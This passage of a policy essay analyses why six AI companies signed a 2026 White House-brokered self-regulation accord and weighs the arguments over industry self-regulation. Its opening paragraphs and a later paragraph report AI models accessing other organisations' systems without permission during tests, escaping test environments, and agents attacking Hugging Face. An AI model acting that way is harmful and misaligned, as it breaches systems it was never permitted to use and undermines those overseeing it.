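Recent security failures influenced the accord. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission during tests. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The accord's wording on hacking addresses this problem. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (as cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

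However, only three of the six signatories made those disclosures. The other three may have signed because they worried about the industry's reputation, as chemical companies did after the Bhopal disaster. But Microsoft and Amazon presumably had similar worries and did not sign.

The threat of a new American law is a weaker explanation than it first appears. In May, sources at leading labs said they were cooperating with the government to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The sources were unnamed, but theory predicts that companies will cooperate when they fear regulation. But the executive order that followed in June only asked companies to give the government early access to their models. The final order cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

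By September the threat of federal regulation seems to have faded further. According to Duball, Trump opposed new federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Companies might still have feared that a future Congress would act. But if the prospect of a federal law had been their main reason for signing, they would have had more reason to sign in May than in September.

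Pressure from existing law was stronger. OpenAI faced a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, whose plaintiffs argued that the agents' autonomy was no defence. Anthropic warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". An outside audit could help a company show a court that it had taken reasonable care. But a critical audit could help plaintiffs, which gives companies a reason to keep audit reports private.

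Europe added to the pressure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and impose large fines, according to The Next Web. Stan reports that on 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of the most capable AI. The accord doesn't exempt anyone from European rules, but a company that already has an auditor may be better prepared for them.

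Other legal threats came too late to explain the signatures. CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, although its investigation began in the summer. In December, Reuters relayed a report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of the same two companies. But these threats could make the companies less willing to abandon the accord.

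Pressure from the White House probably explains the timing better than any lawsuit does. The president invited the chief executives to a meeting about a subject that worried the public and offered them a document with his name on it. Refusing in person would have been awkward, particularly for a company that wanted government contracts or hoped to avoid new rules. The White House had used a similar approach in May 2023, when it brought in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI before companies made voluntary promises, according to its *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

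Companies that sign commitments to please one president may lose interest when another takes over. Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and Axios says his administration then spent a year dismantling Biden's other AI safety efforts.

The accord's weak terms probably explain why it attracted six companies rather than two or three. Meta is the most informative case. Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the standards body in September, then pitched the accord to Trump at a state dinner and drafted it. Meta faced the same public fears and administration in both cases, so those can't explain why it preferred the accord. The accord let Meta choose its own auditor and write its own standards, while the Authority would have given Meta's competitors some influence over both.

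Zuckerberg's reported behaviour resembles that of the American timber companies that responded to a strict label by creating their own. The comparison is limited because both accounts of his role are secondhand reports of private conversations, and he may have disliked the Authority because his rivals proposed it, whatever its terms. Microsoft and Amazon are a counterexample, because even undemanding terms and an invitation from the president did not persuade them.

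### The arguments over self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation have a strong argument that it is faster than legislation. Congress had passed no general law on the most capable AI models, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI "obsolete". The six companies, by contrast, could agree to hire auditors within about three months of signing, and they can revise their standards without waiting for a vote. On this view, the realistic alternative to the accord in 2026 was no joint commitment.

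Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says other questions about governing advanced AI remain unanswered. Supporters can also point to INPO, the nuclear industry's own oversight body, but no American agency has the power over AI labs that the nuclear regulator has over INPO's members.

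Trump argues that AI models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to examine. This is a reason to use industry experts, but it also makes self-regulation less credible, because if government inspectors would struggle to understand a model, an auditor the company hired in a hurry might too.

The best argument against self-regulation is that the companies making the decisions don't bear most of the risk. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the harm requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that drives labs to make unsafe decisions. The accord doesn't change the incentive to race. A lab whose auditor finds weak controls may still release its model if a competitor is about to release one.

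Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI. Representative Lori Trahan wants a law that requires the largest companies to undergo third-party audits and lets federal and state regulators enforce the requirements (*Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*). Her proposal would use many of the same tools as the accord, so the two differ mainly in what happens to a company that refuses or fails an audit.

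The critics also worry that the accord could make such a law less likely, as voluntary restraint does in Maxwell and colleagues' model. The accord's signatories and some of its backers disagree about whether this should happen. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. Basu reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

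The accord acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, much as Congress eventually required stockbrokers to join their self-regulator.
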